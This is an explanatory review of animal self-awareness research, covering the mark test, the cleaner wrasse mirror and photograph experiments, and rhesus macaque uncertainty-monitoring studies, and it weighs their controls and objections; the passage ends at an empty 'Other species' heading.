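# Dissociations among bodily, metacognitive and social self-awareness across species

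## What are bodily, metacognitive and social self-awareness, and how is each tested?

Self-awareness is an individual's awareness of its own body, its own states of mind, or its standing among others. Researchers cannot ask animals about it, so they infer it from behaviour. Since 1970 their best-known tool has been the mark test, in which an animal has a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it then touches the mark or tries to remove it. Most researchers take a pass as evidence of mirror self-recognition, which means treating a reflection as an image of one's own body.

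A species can pass one test of self-awareness and fail another. Rhesus monkeys tend to decline a question when they are likely to get it wrong, which looks like a kind of self-knowledge, but they fail the mark test unless people train them. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has passed the mark test in published experiments, but there is little evidence so far that it has any other kind of self-awareness. Self-awareness may be several separable capacities, with these animals having different ones, or the tests may just make different demands on eyesight, dexterity and habits. The same question arises for people who lose part of their self-knowledge through brain damage, and for robots and language models, which might have some components of self-awareness without the rest.

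### Three kinds of self-awareness

In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia argued for distinguishing four types of self-awareness instead of treating it as a single phenomenon. One type, narrative identity, is a sense of one's own life as something like a story, with memories, relationships and plans. He thought it the most likely of the four to be uniquely human. The other three correspond roughly to the kinds that animal experiments try to test for.

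Bodily self-awareness means taking one's own size, weight, position or movement into account when acting, as a tall man does when he ducks under a low beam. DeGrazia defines it more strictly, as an awareness of one's body as one's own and as under one's direct control. He described how an infant might acquire this awareness from feeling something in both her hand and her foot when she grabs her foot, but only in her hand when she grabs a plastic block.

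Metacognition means monitoring or controlling one's own cognitive states, such as memory or certainty. Someone who stops halfway through dialling a number to look it up, because she no longer trusts her memory of the last digits, is using metacognition. DeGrazia distinguished having a mental state from being aware of having it. An uncertain animal will be slow and make mistakes whether or not it is aware of its uncertainty, so slowness and mistakes are not evidence of metacognition. DeGrazia also counted thinking about other individuals' minds as metacognition. It is clearer to call that mental-state attribution, which means treating others as seeing, knowing, wanting or believing things. Many psychologists call it theory of mind.

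Social self-awareness is awareness of oneself as one individual among others, including how one appears to them. A job applicant who checks her teeth for spinach before an interview has it. DeGrazia gives an example of a simpler form, in which an animal behaves as if it knew that a companion is stronger, that the two of them have groomed each other, and that it should therefore help him in a fight. The animal need not know what its companion is thinking.

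### The mark test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in *Chimpanzees* (1970), a two-page report. He described the experiment again, with more detail and some reflection, in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977).

Gallup's subjects were preadolescent chimpanzees born in the wild. There were four, according to *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026), a history of the test and its later use in court. Each chimpanzee lived alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room and spent ten days with a full-length mirror. Gallup sampled their behaviour and classed responses as social or self-directed. Social responses were anything a chimpanzee would normally do to another chimpanzee, such as bobbing, vocalising or threatening. Self-directed responses were those in which the chimpanzee used the mirror to direct actions at its own body, such as grooming parts it could not otherwise see,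 picking food from between its teeth, blowing bubbles or making faces. At first, most responses were social. After the second or third day, the chimpanzees began using the mirror on themselves and spent less time looking into it.

By then Gallup believed that the chimpanzees recognised themselves, but he doubted that his impressions would convince anyone else. So after the tenth day he anaesthetised each one, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with bright red dye. He had tested the dye on his own skin several days earlier and found that it had no smell or feel. The chimpanzees were unconscious when he marked them and could not see those spots directly, so if the procedure worked, they could discover the marks only by using a mirror.

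Once the chimpanzees had woken, Gallup counted how often they happened to touch a marked spot without the mirror. When he brought the mirror back, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often. They reached for the marked eyebrow over twice as often as for the marked ear, and they spent more time looking at their reflections. Several times, a chimpanzee inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye, although the dye had long since dried.

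A chimpanzee might touch its own face just because it sees what it takes for a stranger with a red brow. To check, Gallup anaesthetised and marked comparable chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, a later study that copied this control, puts their number at two. These chimpanzees did not touch the marks or show any other self-directed behaviour, and they reacted to the reflection as to another chimpanzee. Gallup concluded that the other animals had learned to recognise themselves during their ten days with the mirror. He also tested rhesus, stumptail and Java macaques, giving them up to 21 days of exposure to a mirror. None showed self-directed behaviour or used the mirror to investigate the marks.

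Gallup recalled in the Nautilus article *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* that the outcome was "clear as day" and "didn't require any statistics". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Self-recognition in primates* (1995) that statistics were needed. Gallup had published group totals, so readers could not tell whether every chimpanzee had touched its marks or one had done most of the touching. Heyes also suggested that touches might have risen because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Chimpanzees touch their faces a lot, anaesthetic suppresses movement, and the count without the mirror always came first, a few hours after the drug. The later figures she collected showed increases much smaller than a factor of 25. In one study, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks 2.5 times on average without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, and the animals varied enormously.

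Heyes proposed a better count that would include touches to the unmarked eyebrow and ear. An animal that is using the mirror should favour the marked side when the mirror is present but not when it is absent. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito replied in *The Mirror Test* that a 1997 study had since made much the same comparison. They reported that the chimpanzees concentrated almost entirely on the marked features and did so only when they could see themselves. They added that most researchers wait for the animal to recover fully from the anaesthetic, sometimes for more than 24 hours, which answers most of the worry about its effects. It does not answer Heyes's other objection, that an animal could use a mirror to inspect its body without having any concept of itself.

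A failed mark test is harder to interpret than a pass, because the animal may see the mark and not care. Researchers therefore add a control mark on a body part the animal can see directly, such as the wrist or belly. *Wild recognition*, a study of baboons, used a harmless laser dot for this purpose. If an animal ignores a dot on its own arm, the fact that it also ignores one on its face is not evidence either way about self-recognition.

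### Tests without a mirror

In a typical body-size task, a partition with an opening separates the animal from something it wants. The experimenter changes the size of the opening between trials and watches whether the animal slows down, stops or looks for another way round before it reaches a hole that is too small. The reaction has to come before the animal reaches the hole, because an animal that gets stuck will back out whether or not it knows its own size. An animal could also pass the test just by habitually avoiding small holes. Testing large and small individuals on the same openings helps rule this out, because a small dog should still go through a hole that stops a big one. Other versions use weight instead of size. The animal has to hand over a mat it is standing on, and must step off first.

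Uncertainty tasks let the animal decline to answer. In the version by David Smith and colleagues that DeGrazia describes, a monkey uses a joystick to answer questions about visual patterns on a screen. A right answer earns a food pellet, and a wrong one brings a time-out, which delays the next trial. The monkey can also choose a "pass" icon, which earns nothing but starts the next trial at once. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to the monkey, a time-out −3 and a pass 0. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A monkey that could judge its own chances would therefore answer above that level and pass below it. The experimenter mixes easy and hard trials and checks whether the monkey passes where errors are likely. This pattern is called uncertainty monitoring, a term that also covers seeking information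 or betting low when one is likely to be wrong. A monkey might show the pattern without consulting any inner state, for instance by passing by default whenever two answers attract it equally.

In a common perspective-taking task, two animals of unequal rank compete for food. The lower-ranking animal can see two pieces, one of which a barrier hides from its rival. The experimenter gives the lower-ranking animal a short head start and records which piece it goes for. If it keeps track of what the rival can see, it should prefer the hidden one. A transparent barrier in the same place serves as a control because it hides nothing. The task tests mental-state attribution, and it bears on social self-awareness only if the animal also treats itself as something the rival can see. Some designs get closer to testing this by letting the animal choose between an approach that hides its own body and one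 that exposes it. DeGrazia's case for social self-awareness in animals rests mainly on how they behave in their groups, such as whom they groom, defend and defer to. This behavior is richer evidence than a choice between two pieces of food, but it is much harder to control.

### When the tests disagree

A dissociation occurs when one ability or test result is present and another is absent. Suppose Anna passes a spelling test and fails an arithmetic test. This single dissociation is weak evidence that spelling and arithmetic are separate abilities, because the arithmetic test may just have been harder. If Ben passes arithmetic and fails spelling, the two children together show a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because if arithmetic were the harder test for everyone, Ben should have failed it too. The results could still reflect how the tests were given. If the teacher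 read the spelling words aloud and printed the sums in tiny type, Ben may have failed spelling because he is hard of hearing, and Anna may have failed arithmetic because she forgot her glasses.

The macaque and the wrasse are a poor match for Anna and Ben. Macaques took the mark test and failed it, but few people have looked for the ability that the wrasse would have to lack for the comparison to hold. There is too little evidence so far to say that the wrasse lacks it.

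These patterns matter because Gallup's account of self-awareness left little room for them. In 1977 Gallup distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, identified self-awareness with the second, and proposed the mirror as a way to detect it in animals. This already tied mirror self-recognition to something very like metacognition. He later extended the idea to other minds. Gallup and colleagues argued that an animal cannot work out whose image it is seeing without a sense of self, and that an animal with a sense of self can use its own experience to model what others feel and know. Species that fail with mirrors should therefore also lack sympathy, deliberate deception and other abilities that depend on understanding other minds. The introduction to *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes the cruder inference usually drawn from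 the test, that chimpanzees that pass are self-aware and macaques, which nearly always fail, are not.

All this assumes that if self-awareness is one capacity, an animal should pass all good tests of it or fail them all. A macaque that monitors its uncertainty but ignores its reflection clearly does not fit this pattern.

But the prediction assumes that there is a single capacity and that animals pass each test if, and only if, they have it. A mismatch shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. It is reasonable to doubt the tests first, just as people would doubt a thermometer if two in the same bath gave different readings.

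Tests of self-awareness can give wrong results in several ways. Every test has task demands, meaning anything it requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure, such as sharp vision, hands or an interest in marks. A subject that has the capacity but cannot meet the demands produces a false negative. In 1977, Gallup named porpoises as promising candidates because of their large brains, but wondered how to test an animal with flippers instead of arms. Training can also produce a misleading pass. Other psychologists trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies, which Gallup and colleagues compared to teaching people the answers to an IQ test.

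Self-awareness might also come in degrees. Gallup granted in a footnote that the sharp break he saw between great apes and monkeys could arise because the method detects self-recognition but doesn't measure its degree. A monkey might then have enough self-awareness to pass an easy test but too little to pass a demanding one, so its results would conflict even though both tests depended on the same capacity.

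Each of these explanations can be checked. The simplest check is a control mark, which tests whether an animal is indifferent to marks in general. Gallup and colleagues reported that animals that ignored marks on their faces did respond to marks on their wrists or bellies. Heyes reasonably objected that touching a wrist takes less effort than touching a head, but indifference alone no longer seems enough to explain the failures. Anyone who attributes them to the test has to identify some other demand that the animals could not meet.

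## Does the cleaner wrasse recognise itself in a mirror, and what else does it know of itself?

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, lives on coral reefs and eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. It finds food by spotting small dark dots, so it is unlikely to fail a mark test because it doesn't care about marks. Critics suspect that it passes because of this interest in dots rather than because it recognises itself.

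### The first mark test

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, kept ten wild-caught wrasses alone in tanks with a mirror covering one wall. Seven attacked their reflections, mostly by mouth-to-mouth fighting, and stopped within a week. On days three and four, those seven performed odd movements in front of the mirror about 36 times an hour. They dashed along the glass, quivered, or swam upside down, which healthy cleaner wrasses practically never do. Each fish had one or two favourite moves. After that, the fish spent more time close to the mirror without fighting. Fish that saw another wrasse through clear glass made none of the odd movements.

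Gallup's chimpanzees also stopped treating the reflection as a stranger before they used it to inspect their own bodies. Researchers describe an intermediate stage in chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins, called contingency testing, in which the animal checks whether the reflection's movements follow its own.

Paint works poorly on a wet animal covered in mucus, so the team anaesthetised the fish at night and injected a dot of soft plastic, one millimetre by two, just under the skin. The dot was brown, to look like a parasite. A wrasse has nothing to touch its throat with, but many fish scrape themselves against rocks to remove parasites, so the team counted scrapes.

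The team watched each fish under four conditions: with a mirror and no mark, with a mirror and a transparent dot, with a brown dot and the mirror covered, and with a brown dot and the mirror uncovered. Four fish had the dot on the side of the head, which was uninformative because wrasses scrape their faces anyway. The other four had it on the throat. Three of these scraped their throats, 37 times in total, and only when they had the brown dot and could see the mirror.

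The fish that scraped most, 16 times, was one of the three that had barely fought the mirror or made odd movements in front of it, while the throat-marked fish that never scraped had done plenty of both. This may be chance, since there were only four fish, but it fits poorly with the idea that wrasses must go through those stages to work out whose reflection they are seeing.

Kohda and colleagues concluded that cleaner wrasse met the criteria of the mark test, but that this did not make the fish self-aware. They argued that a wrasse can treat what it sees in the mirror as part of its own body without any further awareness of itself. They added that the same result should be interpreted the same way for an ape and a fish.

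### The objections

The paper's academic editor, the primatologist Frans de Waal, published a commentary alongside it, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019). The first of his three main objections was that an injected dot probably hurts or itches. The transparent dot showed that the feeling alone does not make a wrasse scrape, but feeling and seeing a mark together might. Macaques ignore marks they can only see, but they have used mirrors to groom around surgical implants on their heads.

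De Waal's second objection was that scraping is a fixed movement that many fish make with or without a mirror, whereas a chimpanzee's behaviour is much more varied when it explores its teeth with a finger while watching its reflection. His third objection was that nobody can tell whether upside-down swimming is contingency testing. He put the wrasse at the level of monkeys, below apes, but granted that a fish that took its reflection for another fish would have no obvious reason to scrape itself.

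Gallup objected to the use of a parasite-like mark. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, he said wrasses have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation" with such blemishes. He suggested to National Geographic that a wrasse scraping its throat may be trying to alert the "other fish" to a parasite.

Kohda's group answered in 2022 with *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, which reports six experiments on 35 new fish. All fourteen fish given the standard test with a brown dot scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. The team also counted face and body scraping in eight fish. It stayed at about 3.5 times an hour throughout, so the fish had not simply become itchier or more active.

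To test how wrasse respond to a sensation in the throat, the group injected six more fish about three millimetres deep, instead of less than one. These fish scraped 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 times with one, so wrasse with an irritated throat evidently scrape even without a mirror. Fish with the shallow dot never scraped without a mirror, so the dot cannot have bothered them much. It could still have caused a faint sensation that mattered only once they also saw what looked like a parasite, which is close to what de Waal proposed.

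The response depended on the colour of the mark. Six of the fourteen fish also had blue and green dots of the same material in the same place, and none of them scraped at either colour or spent extra time in the posture that would show them their throats. The group had expected this, reasoning that a wrasse wants to be rid of a parasite but has no reason to mind a blue dot. If the first experimenters had used blue marks, the cleaner wrasse would now be wrongly listed among the species that fail the test.

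In this comparison, the fish always received the brown dot last, after two other injections. The order probably doesn't explain the result, since ten fish in a later experiment received a brown dot with no earlier injection and all ten scraped.

Gallup could still reply that a hardwired preoccupation with parasites would produce the colour effect. But that preoccupation would lead a wrasse to bite at a parasite on another fish, because that is how it feeds. When the team stuck brown dots on the mirror itself in 2019, the fish neither bit them nor scraped. In 2022 the team put six marked fish next to other marked fish, separated by clear glass, and none scraped in two hours. If scraping were a reflex triggered by the sight of a parasite, or a signal to a fish that has one, some of them should have scraped. However, these fish may have had fewer good views of the dot, because a neighbour, unlike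 a reflection, does not show its throat whenever a fish looks for it.

In the last of these controls, the group moved the mirror, and six wrasses stayed calm. Two macaques that had grown used to a mirror became aggressive again when experimenters moved it to another side of the cage. The group acknowledged that the wrasses' calm proves little by itself, because a wrasse could have grown used to one particular "other fish" and recognised it anywhere.

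### Photographs, and public and private self-awareness

The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes public from private self-awareness. Public self-awareness is attention to things about oneself that others can also observe, such as behaviour and appearance, as when a man notices that he has buttoned his coat wrongly. Private self-awareness is attention to things about oneself that nobody else can observe, such as emotions, sensations and goals, as when he notices that he is nervous.

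Morin argues that an animal could pass the mark test with public self-awareness alone. It feels itself move left, sees the figure in the mirror move left at the same moment, and links the two. Psychologists call this kinaesthetic-visual matching, and it doesn't require the animal to know what it looks like.

A photograph does not move, so a wrasse cannot recognise itself in one by matching the image's movements to its own. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a wrasse that recognises itself in a photograph must be comparing the picture with a stored mental image of its own face. They argued that because a mental image is a mental state, the fish must have private self-awareness.

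Researchers first tested ten cleaner wrasse that had never seen a mirror. The fish attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers alike, about 25 times in five minutes. After a week with a mirror and a mark test, which all ten passed, they attacked a stranger's photograph 20.2 times on average and their own only 1.4 times. Tests with composite photographs showed that the fish were clearly responding to the face. A stranger's body with the fish's own face drew 2.1 attacks, and the fish's own body with a stranger's face drew 19.

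This shows that wrasses know that face, but they might know it only as the face of a harmless fish they have watched for a week. Paper wasps and many fishes recognise individuals by their faces (reviewed in Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025, *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*).

To test this explanation, the 2023 team relied on the fact that territorial fish tolerate a neighbour that stays in its place but attack it if it disappears and comes back. They let eight wrasses get used to a neighbour, hid it for a day and then showed them a photograph of its face. The fish attacked the photograph 9.1 times, compared with 17.5 times for a stranger's face and 1.5 times for their own after a day without a mirror. The team took this as evidence that the fish did not see their own face as a neighbour's. But the fish had lived with a mirror for months and had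 known the neighbour for only a few days, so they might have attacked their own face less because it was much more familiar.

The third experiment is much harder to explain in this way. Eight fish that had spent a week with a mirror, but had never taken a mark test, saw a photograph of themselves with a brown dot painted on the throat. Their own throats were unmarked. Six of the eight scraped. None scraped when shown their own photograph without a dot, or a marked photograph of a fish they had lived next to for a week. This time the two faces were about equally familiar. If a fish were equally likely to scrape after seeing either marked photograph, the chance that all six scrapers would respond only to their own would be 1 in 64.

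The experiment also does more than any other to answer de Waal's first objection, because the fish were not injected and so could not have been reacting to the feel of an injection. The result counts against Gallup's idea about signalling too, unless wrasses signal to the fish in the mirror but not to a familiar neighbour.

I would call this self-recognition if the numbers were larger. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish scraped only once.

 

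Even if six of eight is the true rate, a stored image of its own face does not show that a wrasse has private self-awareness. A face is part of the fish's appearance, which Morin counts as public. Having a mental image also differs from being aware of having one. A wrasse that remembers its neighbour's face has a mental image too, and nobody concludes from this that it is attending to its own mind. The photograph tests suggest that wrasses learn to connect a particular face with their own bodies, which is more than recognising a familiar face but considerably less than knowing their own thoughts.

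### Knowing its own size

Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, looked beyond face recognition and tested whether wrasses know how big they are. Size matters a great deal to wrasses because the bigger fish usually wins a fight. The team showed each of 15 fish photographs of unfamiliar fish that were 10% larger than the subject, the same size, or 10% smaller, and measured how long the subject faced each photograph with its fins spread when it first approached. Eight fish then had a week with a mirror and passed the mark test, while seven had no mirror. Afterwards all 15 saw a new set of photographs.

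Before seeing a mirror, the fish displayed aggressively at photographs of strangers regardless of size. The eight fish then given mirror experience displayed less at larger and same-sized strangers than at smaller ones, while the other seven remained as aggressive as before. A partition kept the fish from seeing the mirror and the photograph at once, so the team inferred that they were comparing the stranger with a remembered image of their own bodies.

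The statistics are less clear than this suggests. If the mirror taught the fish their size, a photograph's size should affect fish that had used a mirror differently from fish that had not. The team's full model showed that fish with mirror experience became less aggressive overall, but it did not show this difference. The effect of size appeared when the team analysed the mirror group separately.

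The effect also has a simpler explanation. A wrasse with a mirror spends its first days fighting an opponent exactly its own size and never loses. It could learn that a fish of that size is an even match and that it should avoid larger ones, without learning that the opponent was itself. The control fish had no such opponent. Testing a group that spent the week next to a live wrasse of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

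In the preliminary trials, wrasses that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of fish 10% larger than themselves, but not of fish 20% larger. They seem to have a rough sense of their own size. That counts as bodily self-awareness, though choosing which fish to fight is less direct evidence of it than choosing which hole to swim through.

### Marks before mirrors

In the experiments so far, most of the fish had spent about a week or more with a mirror before the mark test. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered a mirror. Seven attacked the reflection, typically for eight or nine minutes, and then mostly kept away from the mirror for a while. Then all nine approached it, leaned or lined up with it, and looked at the reflection, sometimes while swimming away. Six scraped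 their throats within two hours, the fastest after about half an hour, and a seventh did so later.

The team argued that learning by association could not work this quickly, so the fish must already have had a sense of self when they first saw the mirror. They then inferred that self-awareness is at least as old as the bony fishes.

Half an hour may be long enough for learning, though. The mirror covered a wall of a tank 45 centimetres long, and wrasses can see almost all the way round themselves. A fish could therefore have seen its reflection match its movements thousands of times in that period. Kohda's group noted the near-constant exposure in 2022, when they ran almost the same experiment and five of nine fish without mirror experience scraped within two hours. The group wrote that this result could count for or against self-recognition. Before deciding, they wanted to know how unmarked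 fish behave in their first hour with a mirror. Sogawa and colleagues took a very similar result as firm evidence of self-recognition.

Gallup's original control does not settle the question. His two chimpanzees without mirror experience ignored their marks, but he watched them with the mirror for only 30 minutes, about as long as the fastest wrasse needed.

The 2025 study also reopened the question of whether the fish feel the dot. It had no comparison group with transparent dots and relied on the earlier controls. In SciTechDaily's *Tiny Fish Stun Scientists With Mammal-Like Intelligence* (2026), Sogawa explained the fish's speed by saying that they were "likely aware of something unusual on their body" before they could see it. If Sogawa is right, these fish took the combined test of touch and sight that de Waal described, and the group's earlier claim that wrasses cannot feel the dot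 is wrong. The marked photographs remain the best evidence that touch is unnecessary.

De Waal's doubts about the odd swimming also look better founded now. Sogawa and colleagues found that the dashes and quivers, which the earlier papers had called contingency testing, came mainly in the days after the fish first scraped. They now interpret these movements as exploration of how mirrors work, and apply the term contingency testing to the leaning and looking that came before. On days three and four, three fish also picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them near the mirror, and followed them down while touching the glass. This may well be exploration of the mirror, but it involves three fish and a lot of interpretation, and the group was also confident in its earlier interpretation of the dashes, which it has since changed.

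### Has anyone else repeated it?

Kohda and colleagues count 37 passes among 38 fish given a brown mark and a mirror covering a whole side of the tank. The count cannot include all the fish that were marked before they first saw a mirror, because four of the nine such fish in 2022 did not scrape within the two hours. The pass rate is still remarkable, given that the same group estimates that about 40% of tested chimpanzees pass.

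All these experiments came from Kohda's laboratory in Osaka. The 2022 team described its first experiment as a replication because new students marked the fish and scored the videos, but Kohda checked their scoring. Researchers outside the group, who did not know the details of the trials, checked a sample of some other measurements, and their results agreed closely with the originals. This makes careless scoring less likely, but it does not test whether the effect depends on tanks, suppliers or procedures that would differ in another laboratory.

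No laboratory outside the collaboration appears to have published a replication. Gallup and Anderson had reasonably asked for positive results from different laboratories before accepting that any species recognises itself. Two of five magpies passed a well-known mark test in 2008, but Soler and colleagues found no evidence of self-recognition when they repeated the experiment in 2020. The wrasse results are more consistent than the magpie results were, and the controls are better, but a single outside replication of the marked-photograph test would be stronger evidence than another dozen passes in Osaka.

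### What else has anyone tested?

There is little evidence of self-awareness in cleaner wrasses beyond the work on mirrors, photographs and body size. Kohda and colleagues briefly cite work suggesting that the fish have some basic episodic-like memory, which is memory of what happened, where and when. Human episodic memory includes a sense of having been there oneself, but an animal can remember an event's details without that sense, which is why researchers add "-like". Success on a test of this memory would therefore be weak evidence of self-awareness.

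The other line of work, by McAuliffe and colleagues, suggests that wrasses are sensitive to what their partners can see. This is relevant to whether wrasses attribute mental states to others, and might be relevant to social self-awareness if a wrasse considers whether its partner can see what it is doing. But the wrasse could also have learned which situations end badly without considering what anyone else sees. Kobayashi and colleagues call the evidence on both memory and other minds "rudimentary", which seems right.

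Nobody appears to have given wrasses a proper test of metacognition. The closest thing is a side result of the body-size study, in which fish with mirror experience often left a stranger's photograph, visited the mirror, and swam straight back. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that the fish might be uncertain about their own size and checking it, which would be a form of uncertainty monitoring, but said this needed further research.

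If the wrasses checked the mirror because they were unsure of their own size, they should have checked most when the stranger was the same size, since that comparison is hardest. They made the most trips when the stranger was larger, which fits worry about a dangerous opponent at least as well as doubt about their own size. A better test would adapt the monkeys' joystick task for fish. Until someone runs such a test, the wrasse's metacognition is untested, and it would be a mistake to record it as absent.

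## Do rhesus macaques know when they are uncertain?

Rhesus macaques show the opposite pattern to the cleaner wrasse. They usually fail the mark test, but since the 1990s they have done well on most versions of a test for whether they can tell when they don't know something.

### Declining a test before seeing it

Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) describes the best-known experiment. Hampton briefly showed each of two male macaques a picture on a touchscreen, and after a delay the monkey had to pick it out from among four. He lengthened the delay until the monkeys made a fair number of mistakes, because a monkey that always remembers has no reason to decline the test.

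On two-thirds of trials, the monkey had a choice at the end of the delay, before the four pictures appeared. It could touch one icon to take the test, which earned a favourite food for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or touch another to skip the test and get a less desirable food for certain. On the other third of trials, it could only take the test.

The forced tests are there for comparison. Suppose a monkey remembers 60% of the pictures and guesses among the four options on the rest. On forced tests it will score 70%, with 60% from memory and 10% from lucky guesses. If it skips tests at random, it will also score 70% on the ones it takes. If it skips the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, it will score 100%. So if a monkey does better on chosen tests than on forced ones, its choices depend on its memory.

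Hampton's monkeys were significantly more accurate on the tests they chose to take, as Templer (2009) recounts in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. Crystal (2019) reproduces one monkey's results, in which this advantage was largest on the difficult tests, which followed long delays.

On a few unannounced trials, Hampton left out the picture but kept the delay and the choice. The monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. He was worried that a noise or an itch during the delay might disturb a monkey's memory, and that the monkey might learn over many trials to decline after such distractions. But a monkey relying on distractions would have no extra reason to decline when the picture was missing. It might still have declined because the trial looked odd, since the picture was visibly missing, but that would not explain why it did better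 on the ordinary tests it chose to take.

Later experiments examined what information monkeys use to decide whether to take a memory test. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton, 2025), monkeys received two pellets for a correct answer and one for declining the test, so taking it yielded more pellets on average only when the chance of being right was above one half. The researchers adjusted the delay for each monkey until that monkey scored between 45% and 70%.

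Nasrini and colleagues compared working memory and familiarity in six male rhesus macaques. People use working memory when they repeat a phone number until they can dial it. Familiarity is the sense of having seen something before, such as a face, and it comes only when the thing reappears. The monkeys judged their memory accurately in both kinds of task, whether they did so during the delay before the test or once the test was on the screen. Brown, Basile and colleagues had earlier found that judgements made before a test rely more on working memory, while those made during it can also draw on familiarity. The monkeys therefore seem to have more than one signal for judging their memory.

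### Betting on an answer already given

Kornell, Son and Terrace had rhesus monkeys rate their confidence in each answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes the memory version, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then nine at once, only one of which came from the original six. After touching one of the nine, but before learning whether it was right, the monkey chose between a high-confidence and a low-confidence icon. High confidence earned a large reward if the answer was right, and low confidence earned a small one either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors.

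The monkeys also transferred their betting from perceptual tests to this memory test. A monkey that had only learned which displays to bet low on would have had to learn how to bet again.

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, a review of such experiments, Hampton pointed out that these monkeys could have learned to bet low whenever they had been slow to answer. Monkeys tend to be slower when they are wrong, and these monkeys did bet low after slow answers. The rule would also work on any new test. A monkey that has to choose before the test appears cannot use this rule, because it has not yet answered. Morgan and colleagues later had rhesus monkeys bet before the test as well as after it, and their bets matched their accuracy in both cases.

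### Learned cues

Hampton distinguishes private from public ways of judging what one knows. A psychologist who is asked whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her memory, which nobody else can do for her. But a friend can judge about as well as she can whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, based on her job and what six-year-olds tend to ask. An animal can likewise use public information to make sensible decisions about which tests to take, without consulting its own mind.

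The first published experiment on animal metacognition, by David Smith and colleagues in 1995, had this problem. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz. Those tones were the hardest, but the dolphin had also missed rewards on them most often. It could have learned to press the third paddle for that range of pitches just as it had learned to use the other two. Hampton suggested moving the whole task to a higher range of pitches and checking whether the dolphin immediately declined the hard trials there. He made the same criticism of an early experiment in which monkeys judged how densely dots filled a box.

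Smith's group ran a better experiment in 1998, in which two rhesus monkeys saw a list of four shapes and then judged whether a test shape had been on it. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items on a list best, and these two declined the test more often when the shape came from the middle. Smith's group had assigned the shapes to positions at random, and nothing on the screen showed where a shape had been, so the monkeys could not have told from the display which tests were hard. But one monkey, Baker, also often declined when the shape had not been on the list, although he was very accurate on those tests. Hampton wondered whether Baker was slow on them and was using his slowness as a cue to decline.

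The group later deferred the feedback that an animal would need to learn such cues. A monkey received its pellets and time-outs together after several trials, instead of one after each answer, which made it much harder to connect an outcome with a particular display. Deferred feedback does not undo earlier learning, so the control is more convincing when the displays are also new.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the results from these controls and the transfer tests. Eaton and colleagues nevertheless describe a doubt about Hampton's experiment, which is that the monkeys might have learned to skip tests after long delays because skipping then brought more reward. But the delay was the same for chosen and forced tests, so a monkey using only the delay would have done equally well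 on both.

Hampton raised the subtler possibility that a monkey's attention might vary from trial to trial, and that it might have learned to decline the test when it felt inattentive. To explain the trials with no picture, we would also have to assume that seeing a picture makes the monkey attentive. That is possible, but it makes the explanation considerably less simple.

### Response competition

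A monkey that knows the answer will usually reach for it straight away. One that doesn't may hesitate, then touch an on-screen icon for skipping the test because nothing else attracts it more. Researchers call this response competition. They can avoid it by offering the choice before or after the test, as Hampton and Kornell's team did. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, reported that six monkeys transferred the decline response across several new conditions, which is evidence against the idea that they relied on learned cues. However, in the version of the task in Templer's thesis, with food hidden in one of four places, the monkeys could decline while the test was in front of them, so response competition remains a possible explanation.

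Results from the tubes task, which Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001, are also ambiguous. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in plain view and sometimes behind a screen. The animal may choose only one tube, but it can bend down and look through them first. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques all look more often when they have not seen where the food went. They may do this because they know that they don't know where the food is, or an animal that has seen the food hidden may be too strongly drawn to that tube to look first.

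Call tried to separate these explanations by using better food. If competition is responsible, an animal that knows where the food is should be even more eager to grab the right tube and should look less, but the apes looked more. Call compared them to a traveller who keeps checking that he has his passport because the consequences of forgetting it would be so serious. When looking took more effort, the apes mostly gave up the unnecessary looks and kept the useful ones. Subias and colleagues reasonably caution that apes may look at good food just because they like looking at it.

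### Other species

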